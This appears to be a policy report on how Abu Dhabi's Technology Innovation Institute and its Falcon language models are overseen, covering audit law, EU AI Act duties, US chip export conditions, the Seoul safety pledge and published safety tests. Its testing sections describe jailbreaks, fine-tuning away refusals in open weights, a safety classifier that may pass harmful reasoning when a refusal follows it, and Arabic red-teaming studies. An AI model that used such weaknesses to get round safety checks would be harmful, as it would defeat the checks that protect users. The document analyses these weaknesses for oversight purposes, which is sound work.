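| Outside researchers | Yes | Usually | Published weights only | Often | No |

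No body passes all five.

### The Executive Council and AIATC

The Executive Council controls ATRC's budget, so it could refuse to pay for a training run until TII produced test results. But the same person chairs the Executive Council and ATRC's board, so this supervision is a higher level of management rather than independent oversight.

Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), a law firm's notice, lists regulation among AIATC's roles. But ATRC's chairman and Secretary-General both sit on AIATC, and its published functions do not include testing models.

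A regulator also needs rules to enforce. The UAE has governed AI mainly through strategies, a charter and laws on neighbouring subjects such as data and cybercrime. The federal authority approved in June 2026 is to propose AI legislation, so the country probably has no general AI law yet. If so, neither TII nor a private developer in the country has a statutory duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Whether a future law would bind a state laboratory depends on its scope, and the country's data law, discussed below, is not an encouraging precedent.

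### The Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority

The emirate's public audit authority comes closer to being an independent overseer than any other Emirati body. Its present powers are set out in Law No. 16 of 2023, which replaced its 2020 law and appeared in the Abu Dhabi government's gazette that October. The authority reports directly to the Ruler, who appoints its chairman and approves its separate budget. No other public body may supervise its work. Auditors who leave must normally wait two years before joining an organisation they audited.

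The authority's staff can make surprise visits, copy any document and access an organisation's computer systems. Anyone who withholds documents risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 million dirhams (about 272,000 US dollars), or both. These powers cover all of the emirate's councils and any company in which government bodies hold more than 25 per cent. ATRC is covered, and TII and AI71 almost certainly are too. TACTICA AI would be covered if the state owns more than a quarter of it.

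The 2023 law also fills some of the gaps in ATRC's own statute. ATRC's board still picks its external auditors, but it must follow the authority's rules, and the authority can examine the auditors' working papers. The authority can also investigate complaints about conflicts of interest, including a board member's part in a decision in which he, a relative or a partner has a personal interest. Al Bannai's chairmanship of AI71 would count if he stood to gain from the company's success, for example through shares or a bonus. Divided loyalty between two public posts is much less clearly covered.

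One clause requires every organisation under the authority's control to "separate the supervisory, executive and controlling roles". It was probably written to stop managers from checking their own departments' accounts, since the surrounding clauses deal with payments, contracts and internal audit. Read more broadly, it could mean that ATRC should not both build models and draft the rules for them.

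The authority's main weakness is that the law concerns public money and proper administration, and most of the authority's work is on accounts and the systems that protect them. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority updates Internal Audit Rules* similarly describes a recent revision as involving continuous audits of "financial and operational activities". An auditor could establish that TII had a testing procedure and had followed it, without being able to judge whether the tests were any good.

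The law allows the authority to do more. It may review an organisation's "performance and risks" and hire outside experts, and the Ruler can give it any other task. He could therefore instruct it to have specialists test the next Falcon model before release, and it already has the legal power to obtain the model. This would be the quickest way to create a serious check on TII inside Abu Dhabi.

It would still be a private check. Organisations must carry out the authority's requests and reply within 30 days. If one refuses, the authority's chairman can tell the Ruler, who also settles disputes over its findings. In a dispute over Falcon, he would decide between an auditor he had appointed and a council his son chairs. He might well back the auditor, since he has good reason to want public money well spent. But the public would probably never learn what the auditor had found, because the authority's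 papers are confidential unless its chairman or a court releases them. An employee who leaks them faces one to five years in prison, a fine of 200,000 to 2 million dirhams, or both.

An engineer worried about a model could report to the authority without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but only about a financial or administrative violation. Skipping a safety test might qualify if TII had a written rule requiring the test.

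The UAE's federal auditor also reports to Sheikh Mohamed, as President, according to Aletihad's *UAE President issues Federal Decree-Law establishing UAE Accountability Authority* (2023), so its oversight would not be independent of him.

### Federal data and cybersecurity bodies

The federal data protection law could matter a great deal to a laboratory that trains on web pages and wants to use hospital records. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) generally forbids processing people's data without their consent, but it exempts "government data" and any "governmental entities" that control or process personal data. SMEX, a digital rights group, considers this one of the law's most significant exceptions and argues that the number of exceptions weakens the law's protection.

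ATRC is a government body and is very probably exempt from the data law, but TII's status is less clear. The Falcon 2 licence (TII, 2024) gives the institute's full name as "Technology Innovation Institute – Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", which makes it a company, and the law's definition of an "establishment" includes companies that a local government wholly owns. A person whose data ended up in Falcon could reasonably argue that TII is a company, though TII could also reasonably argue that it is part of the government. AI71, which sells products commercially, would find the exemption harder to claim.

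Winning that argument might achieve little, because the law allows processing without consent to protect the public interest, for scientific studies that follow other legislation, and where people have made the data public themselves. The law also excludes health data that has its own legislation, so other rules would mostly govern the hospital records Al Bannai hoped to use.

According to DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates*, the regulator is the UAE Data Office, and companies' deadline for complying runs from the publication of more detailed regulations. The Data Office can ask to see a company's register of the data it processes and can penalise the company after a breach, but it needs a decision from a judicial authority to get wider information. These powers would not help it find out whether a model could assist a cyberattack.

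The UAE Cybersecurity Council, a federal body, works in a more relevant field. It would have good reason to care if someone stole unreleased weights from TII, or if criminals began using Falcon to write malicious code. Some of its staff could presumably learn fairly quickly to test a model for hacking skills. But responsibility for national cybersecurity does not by itself include the right to inspect a laboratory's models or stop a release, and without both rights the Cybersecurity Council could only advise.

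### Universities and the press

Abu Dhabi's universities have the skill that its auditors lack. MBZUAI trains large models, and its researchers could test Falcon about as well as anyone. Because they also build rival models, they have a motive to look hard for faults, but TII has a reason to dismiss what they find. They have no more right than anyone else to see unreleased Falcon models or TII's internal tests.

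Researchers at Khalifa University and United Arab Emirates University are more exposed to pressure from ATRC because it decides on their grant applications. A computer scientist there who found that Falcon gave dangerous medical advice in Arabic would have to consider how publishing might affect their next application. Their colleagues would have to consider this too, because ATRC's virtual research institutes at the universities employ many people whose work has nothing to do with Falcon.

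ATRC's grants could discourage criticism without anyone at the council making a threat. Researchers can choose safer subjects, such as making Falcon faster, and a head of department can suggest that a harsh paper wait until the grant is renewed. Such caution leaves little trace. Good evidence of it would be a critical researcher whose funding stopped without a scientific reason, or a clear difference between what funded and unfunded researchers publish about Falcon. ATRC's rejected applications and the reviewers' comments on them would help most, but the council does not have to publish them. The grants do not show that ATRC has pressured anyone, but they are a reason not to read much into silence from these universities. They also pay for some of the expertise that any future overseer would need to hire.

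Journalists have even less to work with. State-owned companies publish much of the UAE's press, and coverage of ATRC consists largely of launches, meetings and official statements. The 2021 federal law on "Combatting Rumors and Cybercrimes", listed in DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*, makes it an offence to spread false news online. A reporter with an anonymous source at TII and no documents would be taking a real risk. Foreign journalists are freer to publish, but they have no better access to the laboratory.

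### What the EU AI Act requires of Falcon

The only binding outside rules on general-purpose models that clearly apply to TII are the European Union's, and they apply because Europeans can download Falcon. Under the EU AI Act, a developer becomes a "provider" when it first makes a model available on the European market, which includes offering it for download, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer remains responsible even if it uploads the weights to a site that another company runs.

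The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Only the two largest of the six models pass that threshold, based on the parameter and token counts in *Falcon-H1*. The 3-billion-parameter version took about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, a little under half the threshold. The Commission can still count a model below the threshold if it handles a wide range of tasks well. A model that only transcribes speech would normally not count as general-purpose.

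Providers of general-purpose models have five basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative in the EU. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

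Not every Falcon licence is free enough to qualify. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a licence can require credit and include proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses, but cannot require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Falcon-40B should qualify because it is under Apache 2.0, but Falcon-180B very probably doesn't qualify, because its licence restricts hosting.

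The later models are harder to judge. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), written for Falcon 3, bans illegal uses, harm to minors or other living beings, harmful falsehoods, and defaming, disparaging or harassing others. Most of these bans look like reasonable safeguards, but the one on disparaging people is broader and could cover a rude but lawful article about a politician. The Falcon 2 licence also lets TII change the policy at any time, so users cannot be sure that a permitted use will stay permitted. AI71's paid services are probably not a problem, since a developer may sell optional extras as long as the model itself stays free.

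The demanding safety rules start at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. All of these duties apply to open models too.

Falcon-H1-34B used about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. The Commission also counts the computing that goes into private synthetic data, and other models rewrote much of Falcon-H1's training text. If a 70-billion-parameter model had read and rewritten half of the 18 trillion training tokens, that would have added about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be around 6 × 10²⁴, so Falcon-H1 is very likely below the threshold even on this generous estimate. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those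 of the most advanced ones, but nothing in Falcon's test results suggests the Commission would do so.

The timing also favours TII:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

TII released Falcon-H1 in May 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary of that model's training content. Falcon-H1R and Falcon-Emirati came out in 2026, and if they count as new models, the duties already apply to them. TII could argue that Falcon-H1R is a later stage of a model it had already released, since the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle.

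The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage gives the higher limit only when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and has opened channels for complaints and whistle-blowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The engineer in Abu Dhabi could at least write to the office, although Emirati law on official secrets might make that dangerous.

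The office is understaffed. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It also explains that the EU's delay to its rules on high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these powers. A team of 36 will sensibly look first at the companies that train the largest models, and TII is not one of them.

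TII has not signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. As of September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Not signing is legal, and Meta is not on the list either. The safety chapter would not apply to Falcon at its present size, but signing the other two would have been an easy way for TII to show European users how it documents its models and handles copyright.

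The EU's power over TII depends on whether TII wants European users. TII could write a licence that excludes Europe, and a company that then built Falcon into a product for the European market would become the provider instead. If the AI Office ordered a recall, TII could take down the download page but could not remove copies people already had. Collecting a fine from an Emirati state body with few assets in Europe could take years. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for defence, so it would not apply to TACTICA AI's work for an Emirati military customer.

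### What American chip exports require

TII trained Falcon on chips from Nvidia, an American company, so Washington can influence the institute's models before they are built. In 2025 American officials used that influence mainly to protect the chips. Some felt that a May agreement between the US and the UAE lacked detailed enough security conditions for shipments to a region with close ties to Beijing, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

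The early approvals went to American companies working in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. In November 2025 G42 got permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the permission conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

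The stated conditions therefore concern security rather than model safety. The two can overlap, because guarding a data centre also makes unreleased weights harder to steal. But confirming that 35,000 chips are still in their racks does not show whether a model trained on them would help somebody make a nerve agent. The department has people who could find out, at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. A licence for chips could have required the same kind of test for models trained on them.

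That would be harder to arrange now. By July 2026 the United States had moved the UAE into its most favoured group for export controls, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The UAE government and approved companies, including G42, can import advanced chips without individual licences. TII could probably benefit as part of the government, although as a company it might need its own approval. Some security conditions may remain, but Washington has given up its easiest chance to ask for something new, which was while an Emirati buyer was waiting for a licence.

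### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Hacid's case for transparency is strong for some questions. Anyone with the weights can run Falcon thousands of times on dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. They can also repeat TII's published tests to check the scores. They can train the model further on a few hundred harmful examples and measure how quickly it stops refusing, which is very close to what a criminal would do. TII cannot watch these experiments, choose who runs them or cut off a critic's access, as the developer of a closed model could.

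A foreign government's testing institute or a university in Cairo could publish a serious safety assessment of Falcon-Emirati without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi. A lawyer might hesitate over the licence, because the four bans in the Falcon 3 policy include no exception for safety research and some tests produce material that is illegal in some countries. TII seems unlikely to sue over a careful study, but adding an explicit exception would do TII no harm.

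The weights reveal much less about how TII made the model. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but they cannot recover a list of its training data. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, a September 2025 audit of Falcon-H1's openness, found the weights freely available and the documentation thorough, but found no training code, no datasheet describing the data, and only a small sample of the data itself. The audit slightly overstates how open the data is, because it relies on TII's description of the 2023 models. TII trained Falcon-H1 on much more rewritten text than those models, so the public sample covers even less of its training data. The summary that European law requires by August 2027 could fill part of this gap.

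Outsiders also can't tell from the weights what TII tested before release, what it found or whether a manager overruled a warning. They can't test models that TII keeps to itself or that AI71 trains on a customer's private records. Testing Falcon on its own also doesn't show how it behaves inside a product such as TACTICA AI's, where it may receive live sensor data and work alongside other models.

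The biggest limitation is timing, since outsiders can test a new model only once everyone else can download it too.

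## TII's safety pledge and the public record of testing

Before TII publishes a model's weights, outsiders can judge the model only by the institute's promises and its reports of its own tests. Its main promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which TII and fifteen other organisations signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The other original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and G42, which is also from Abu Dhabi.

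The commitments are voluntary, and no authority can fine a signatory that ignores them. They still matter because the UAE probably has no law that requires TII to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the pledge. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set in advance the limits at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. If no safeguard can keep a risk below its limit, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

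TII could, for example, set a limit on how much a Falcon model may help an amateur make a biological weapon, and test each new model against it. If a model exceeded the limit, TII could retrain and retest it, or keep the weights private. Because TII cannot recall published weights, it has more to gain from pre-release limits than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its limits and procedures, in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. After that, signatories are supposed to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments and what part outsiders play, if any. They may withhold some details for safety or commercial secrecy, but they should share those with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

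That last provision works better for a private company than for TII, because a private company shares its test results with a government that does not own the model. The commitments define the home government as the country's government, so TII would report to the UAE's federal government rather than to Abu Dhabi, the emirate that owns it. But the President of the UAE is also the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, so confidential reporting would add little independent scrutiny. The public part of a framework therefore matters more for TII than for most signatories.

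The signatories also affirmed good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by both staff and outsiders, encouraging third parties to report faults, and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Another is reporting what a model can do, where it fails and which uses are inappropriate. TII publishes some of this information in its technical reports, announcements and use policies.

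### Whether the pledge covers smaller models

TII's best defence is the final paragraph of the commitments, which limits them all to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No Falcon model released since the signing has come close to that level, so TII can fairly argue that the pledge did not oblige it to test Falcon-H1 for biological or cyber risks before release.

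TII could go further and argue that a developer with no frontier models has nothing to put in a framework. The wording gives this some support, because signatories promised a framework to show how they develop "their frontier AI models" responsibly. But TII's newest general-purpose model when it signed was Falcon 2, with 11 billion parameters, so on this reading TII accepted public credit in Seoul for a promise that required nothing of it.

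The host government seems to have expected more. As the summit closed, it announced that leading developers would publish frameworks before the French summit if they had not already done so, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Several signatories that were not at the frontier, including Cohere, Naver and G42, later published frameworks.

A developer also has a practical reason to write its framework early. If it waits until it has trained a powerful model, it will be choosing its limits while its managers want to release that model. TII already had the chips for a much larger model in 2025, so it could need those limits at fairly short notice.

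The exemption is therefore a convincing reason to skip tests of particular Falcon models but a weak one for publishing no framework at all. A short document would have been enough, explaining why TII considered its current models low-risk, naming the test results that would change its mind, and promising to run biology and hacking tests once a model produced those results. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers an example framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

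### Which signatories have published a framework

METR also keeps a list of published frameworks. Twenty signatories had joined by December 2025, four of them after Seoul. The table shows how METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* classified them on 6 December 2025.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
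| Published a related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu AI |

TII had therefore missed the Paris deadline by about ten months. It is less clear whether TII has published a framework since then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, was still online on 20 November 2026 and does not include TII. But METR wrote that version in December 2025, so it would not cover a framework that TII published in 2026.

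Several other signatories also failed to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) applies a stricter standard than METR and counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish, including all three Chinese companies. Mistral and Zhipu train considerably stronger models than TII, so their missing frameworks probably matter more for severe risks today. Unlike TII, though, Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice.

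When the deadline passed, The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge and how clear their risk limits were. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six organisations received an F, according to The Midas Project (2025). These grades are the group's opinion. The announcement did not give TII's grade, but it was very probably an F, because TII had no framework to assess and exactly six of the original sixteen still lacked a full one that December.

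G42 is the most useful comparison because it works in the same emirate and its Jais models are not at the frontier either. Its framework sets limits for offensive hacking and biological threats, including one for a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. METR identified nine elements that safety frameworks tend to share, such as securing the weights, testing at set times and setting conditions for halting development. G42 is one of six companies whose frameworks contain all nine. Operating in Abu Dhabi does not seem to have prevented TII from doing the same.

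Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them low scores. In July 2026 expert reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers gave failing grades to Mistral, which had no framework on METR's list, and to xAI, which had one.

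Because the earlier versions of their policies were public, the reviewers could show that those four companies had retreated. By November 2026 METR listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, and anyone can compare them. If TII privately relaxed its standards for releasing a model, nobody outside TII could tell.

### TII's safety test of Falcon-H1R

The most detailed safety results for a recent Falcon model appear to be in an appendix to the Falcon-H1R report of January 2026. Chaabane and colleagues gave the model 81,970 prompts from existing public test collections. Some prompts made harmful requests directly, while others were jailbreaks, which use tricks such as a fictional story to get around a model's refusals. The researchers evaluated the results with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

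The team scored the model's written reasoning and its final answers separately. The table shows the percentage that Llama Guard classified as safe in some of the tests.

| Test | Prompts | Reasoning only | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests combined | 81,970 | 92.6 | 98.2 |
| ALERT, adversarial prompts | 30,966 | 92.4 | 98.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| CatHarmfulQA | 550 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
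| JailbreakBench, jailbreak prompts | 50 | 80.0 | 90.0 |

TII deserves credit for publishing the weak results along with the strong ones. The overall score of 98.2 per cent means that Llama Guard flagged about 1,500 answers. Two collections, ALERT and SALAD-Bench, supplied 88 per cent of the prompts, so that score mostly reflects how Falcon handles those two.

The model did worst on JailbreakBench's jailbreak prompts, where five of its 50 answers were unsafe. With so few prompts, the true rate of safe answers to such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. Even a low failure rate offers limited protection against a determined attacker who has the weights, because they can keep trying different wordings until one works.

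Chaabane and colleagues argue that the lower scores for reasoning are not a safety failure, because the model has to think about why a request is harmful before refusing it, and the classifier flags that discussion. This is plausible for many of the roughly 6,000 flagged pieces of reasoning. But some could contain real instructions that the final answer leaves out, and the researchers do not report in the appendix that anyone read a sample to check. They suggest that organisations may prefer to show users only the final answer. That helps when a company runs the model, but someone who downloads Falcon can read all of its reasoning.

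Another result raises doubts about the classifier. Llama Guard rated 98.2 per cent of responses safe when it classified the reasoning and answer together, almost the same as for the answers alone. The combined text includes all of the reasoning, so a consistent classifier should have flagged it at least as often as the reasoning by itself, but Llama Guard flagged it only a quarter as often. It probably weights the end of a text heavily, and may pass harmful detail if a refusal follows.

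The scoring also treats any safe response as a success, so a model that refused every request would get 100 per cent. One of the collections, XSTest, is designed largely to test whether models refuse harmless questions, but a safety classifier doesn't measure that.

For the Seoul commitments, the main problem with these tests is that they measure whether Falcon refuses harmful requests, not whether it could help with them. A weak model might give useless advice on making a nerve agent, while a strong one might refuse even though it could give the correct steps. The strong model would score better on TII's tests but be more dangerous with open weights, because a user could train it to stop refusing. To measure severe risk, TII would need to remove the refusals itself and then test the model on difficult biology or hacking tasks. The appendix describes no such test and no work by outside testers.

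### Safety information for the Arabic models

TII published less about safety when it announced Falcon-H1-Arabic the same month. In a short paragraph on limitations, TII warns that the models may reflect biases in their training data and may perform worse on extremely long texts. It recommends that users run their own tests and add "appropriate guardrails" before using the models for sensitive work. The announcement describes training to improve conversation and instruction following, but it includes no test results on harmful requests.

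Passing this work to customers is partly reasonable, because a hospital knows better than TII which mistakes would hurt its patients. But a small company building a customer-service assistant is unlikely to have anyone who can test a model against attacks in several Arabic dialects, and TII could do that testing once for everyone.

AraTrust, one of the tests behind TII's headline Arabic score, covers safety and truthfulness with 522 human-written multiple-choice questions. It is useful for checking whether a model recognises a safe response, but a model can choose the right option and still write a convincing scam message when asked.

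### What outside researchers have tested

Few independent safety results seem to exist for the Falcon models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers have published several tests of Arabic models, but the best-known results concern Falcon's competitors, such as Qatar's Fanar and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. The methods show how outsiders could test Falcon well, and how much the results would depend on who judged them.

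*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding of these tests, in which people both attacked the models and rated each response on a four-point scale. The test used 801 Arabic prompts, covering eight types of harm and eight methods of attack, on seven models, including ALLaM, Fanar, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models failed to defend against half of the unsafe prompts, and the gaps were particularly serious for weapons and illegal substances. Safety training in one language also did not carry over easily to another, so Falcon-H1R's scores may not hold for Falcon-Emirati.

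*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports much more reassuring results from a test of seven models, not including Falcon, with 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 per cent, and Fanar produced only five. The prompts and the judge were different from those used by Abed and colleagues, and some of the models were newer. GPT-5.2 rated the answers, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 77.7 per cent of the 242 answers that the person checked. Their kappa score was a moderate 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

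Changing the automated judge can reverse a safety ranking. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports how Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and an Arabic model called Karnak 1 responded to 8,270 prompts, each in standard Arabic and five dialects. ALLaM 2 ranked safest of the three under two of the automated judges and a majority vote. It ranked least safe under a third judge, PolyGuard, which classed its answers to 2 per cent of the prompts as harmful, against 0.8 per cent for Karnak 1.

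These findings make TII's 98.2 per cent hard to interpret, because it comes from a single automated judge. The score is decent evidence that Falcon-H1R usually refuses obviously harmful requests, but it does little to show that the model is safer than a competitor that scored 96 or 97 per cent on a different test. TII could improve its evidence cheaply by having Arabic speakers check a few hundred answers and publishing how often they disagreed with the classifier.

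### Who runs the Arabic leaderboard

TII has been more eager to publicise its results on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which it helped to create. In January 2026 it announced that Falcon-H1 Arabic was the highest-performing system there and the leading Arabic model available, according to Bernama's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). The leaderboard mainly measures knowledge and language skills, so even first place would be weak evidence of safety.

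Researchers from 2A2I, a community group for Arabic AI, developed the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and with support from TII, according to Middle East AI News' *Hugging Face introduces new Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*. It opened in May 2024, and a second version with harder and more authentically Arabic tests followed in February 2025. Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) thanks TII for sponsoring the hardware that runs the tests. TII also created AlGhafa, one of the test collections.

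Some people worked on both the leaderboard and the model. Three of the nine authors who presented the leaderboard's second version, Basma El Amel Boussaha, Ahmed Alzubaidi and Hakim Hacid, also wrote TII's announcement of Falcon-H1-Arabic eleven months later. A fourth, Ruxandra Cojocaru, had helped create AlGhafa.

TII therefore helped to launch the ranking, paid for at least part of it and supplied one of its tests. For its announcement, TII ran the tests itself using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, instead of the leaderboard's software. TII says the substitution typically changes a result by less than one point. The leaderboard is not an independent check on Falcon in the way an outside laboratory's test would be.

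However, there is no good evidence that TII has manipulated the results, and there is some evidence that it acted fairly. MBZUAI and G42's Inception, which make competing models, supplied several of the other tests. When the second version opened, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked first. In its January comparison, TII used a newer version of ALLaM that scored higher than the one on the leaderboard, which made TII's lead look smaller. The weights and most of the questions are public, so a sceptical competitor could repeat the tests.

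Public questions create a different problem because developers can, without cheating, train on similar material or choose the version of a model that does best on them. Scores will then rise faster than the model's usefulness. Any developer on the leaderboard can do this, but one that helped design the tests probably understands them better than most.

Overlaps like this are common in Arabic AI, where relatively few groups have the skills and money to build good tests. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) presented a Stanford leaderboard built with the company Arabic.AI, whose model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. Stanford publishes every question and every model's response, so readers can check for unfair scoring. TII could do the same for the runs behind its announcement. A stronger check would be a ranking with private questions, such as the one the American company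 Scale launched in December 2024. It relies on human preferences and keeps its 1,000 Arabic prompts secret from developers.

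## Should the body that builds models also advise on the rules?

Outsiders can test a Falcon model only after its release, so any protection before then has to come from rules that somebody writes in advance. ATRC may draft such rules for Abu Dhabi, and its own institute would have to follow them. The argument for giving these two jobs to different bodies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A body that builds models gains from light rules on building them.
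2. A body that advises on the rules shapes what they contain.
3. The body that decides cannot easily correct biased advice.
4. So, if one body both builds and advises, the rules will tend to favour the builder.

The argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest. Drafting a rule involves dozens of choices with no single right answer, such as how long a test should last or what counts as a new model. A drafter who knows that a strict answer would delay a colleague's project can sincerely come to prefer a looser one. The conclusion is only about a tendency, so no single draft from ATRC, fair or lenient, would prove or refute it.

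### How well the premises fit ATRC

ATRC would bear part of the cost of any duty to test models before release. TII would need staff and computing time for the tests and might have to postpone launches, and AI71 would get new models later. ATRC's mandate also favours growth. EDGE's official announcement of its founding, *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020), describes ATRC's task as expanding the "breadth and depth" of Abu Dhabi's research. None of the eleven powers in ATRC's founding law specifically concerns safety.

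A builder gains from rules that suit its own models, and these are not always light. A serious attack that used Falcon would embarrass ATRC more than almost anyone else in the emirate, so its leaders have a reason to want some testing. A builder can also profit from strict rules that mainly burden others. TII might easily afford an expensive test that would stop a university from publishing a model, and a rule that hospital records must stay on local computers could bring customers to AI71. Still, the rules that suit a builder will often be light in practice, even if they sound strict. For example, a duty to test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would probably not cover any Falcon model released so far.

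ATRC shapes the rules through its drafting power, but less than its founding law suggests, because AIATC and the new federal authority now make most AI policy. ATRC's influence on both bodies depends largely on Al Bannai's other posts.

An adviser can also influence rules by proposing nothing. If ATRC never suggests a testing requirement, the Executive Council may never discuss one, leaving no record that anyone rejected it. ATRC does not appear to have published any draft AI rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has written a lenient one, a strict one or none.

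The Executive Council has full power to rewrite or reject a slanted draft, and it could ask G42 or MBZUAI for a second opinion. That would work well when developers disagree, as G42 probably would with a rule that favoured Falcon over Jais. But another developer would be a poor check where all developers want the same thing, such as to avoid the cost of testing models before release. Abu Dhabi probably has few experts on training language models who work outside the organisations that build them.

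The argument therefore applies more narrowly to ATRC, whose advice is most likely to be biased on rules that would burden every developer. This is a prediction from ATRC's incentives, and there is no public evidence that it has misled the Executive Council. Other countries have combined similar roles for long enough to leave a record of the results.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission

For two decades after 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed civilian nuclear power and licensed the companies that used it. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at its test site in Idaho heated a small model of a reactor core, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The result was alarming because the large reactors of the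 time depended on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown that could release radiation, but it was not conclusive because the model core was 9 inches long and a real one was 144 inches.

The AEC tried to keep the results out of public view while a task force studied the problem. It withheld information even from the Joint Committee, the members of Congress who oversaw its work, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its successor as regulator. The committee therefore could not correct the AEC's judgement on the problem. Power companies were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor.

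The AEC's regulators did take the results seriously, and in June 1971 they set interim limits that would force some plants to run at lower temperatures. Public hearings on those limits later took 135 days and led to small but important changes. The secrecy may have damaged the AEC's reputation more than it damaged safety.

The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power also affected its view of how far its own rules should reach. Nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish, but the AEC argued, and the courts agreed, that it had legal authority only over radiation. The AEC also opposed bills that would have given it authority over heat unless coal and oil plants faced the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would be at a disadvantage. This was reasonable, since those plants released heat too, but it was also what a competitor would have argued. A drafter at ATRC could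 argue just as reasonably that Falcon should not face tests that don't apply to foreign models.

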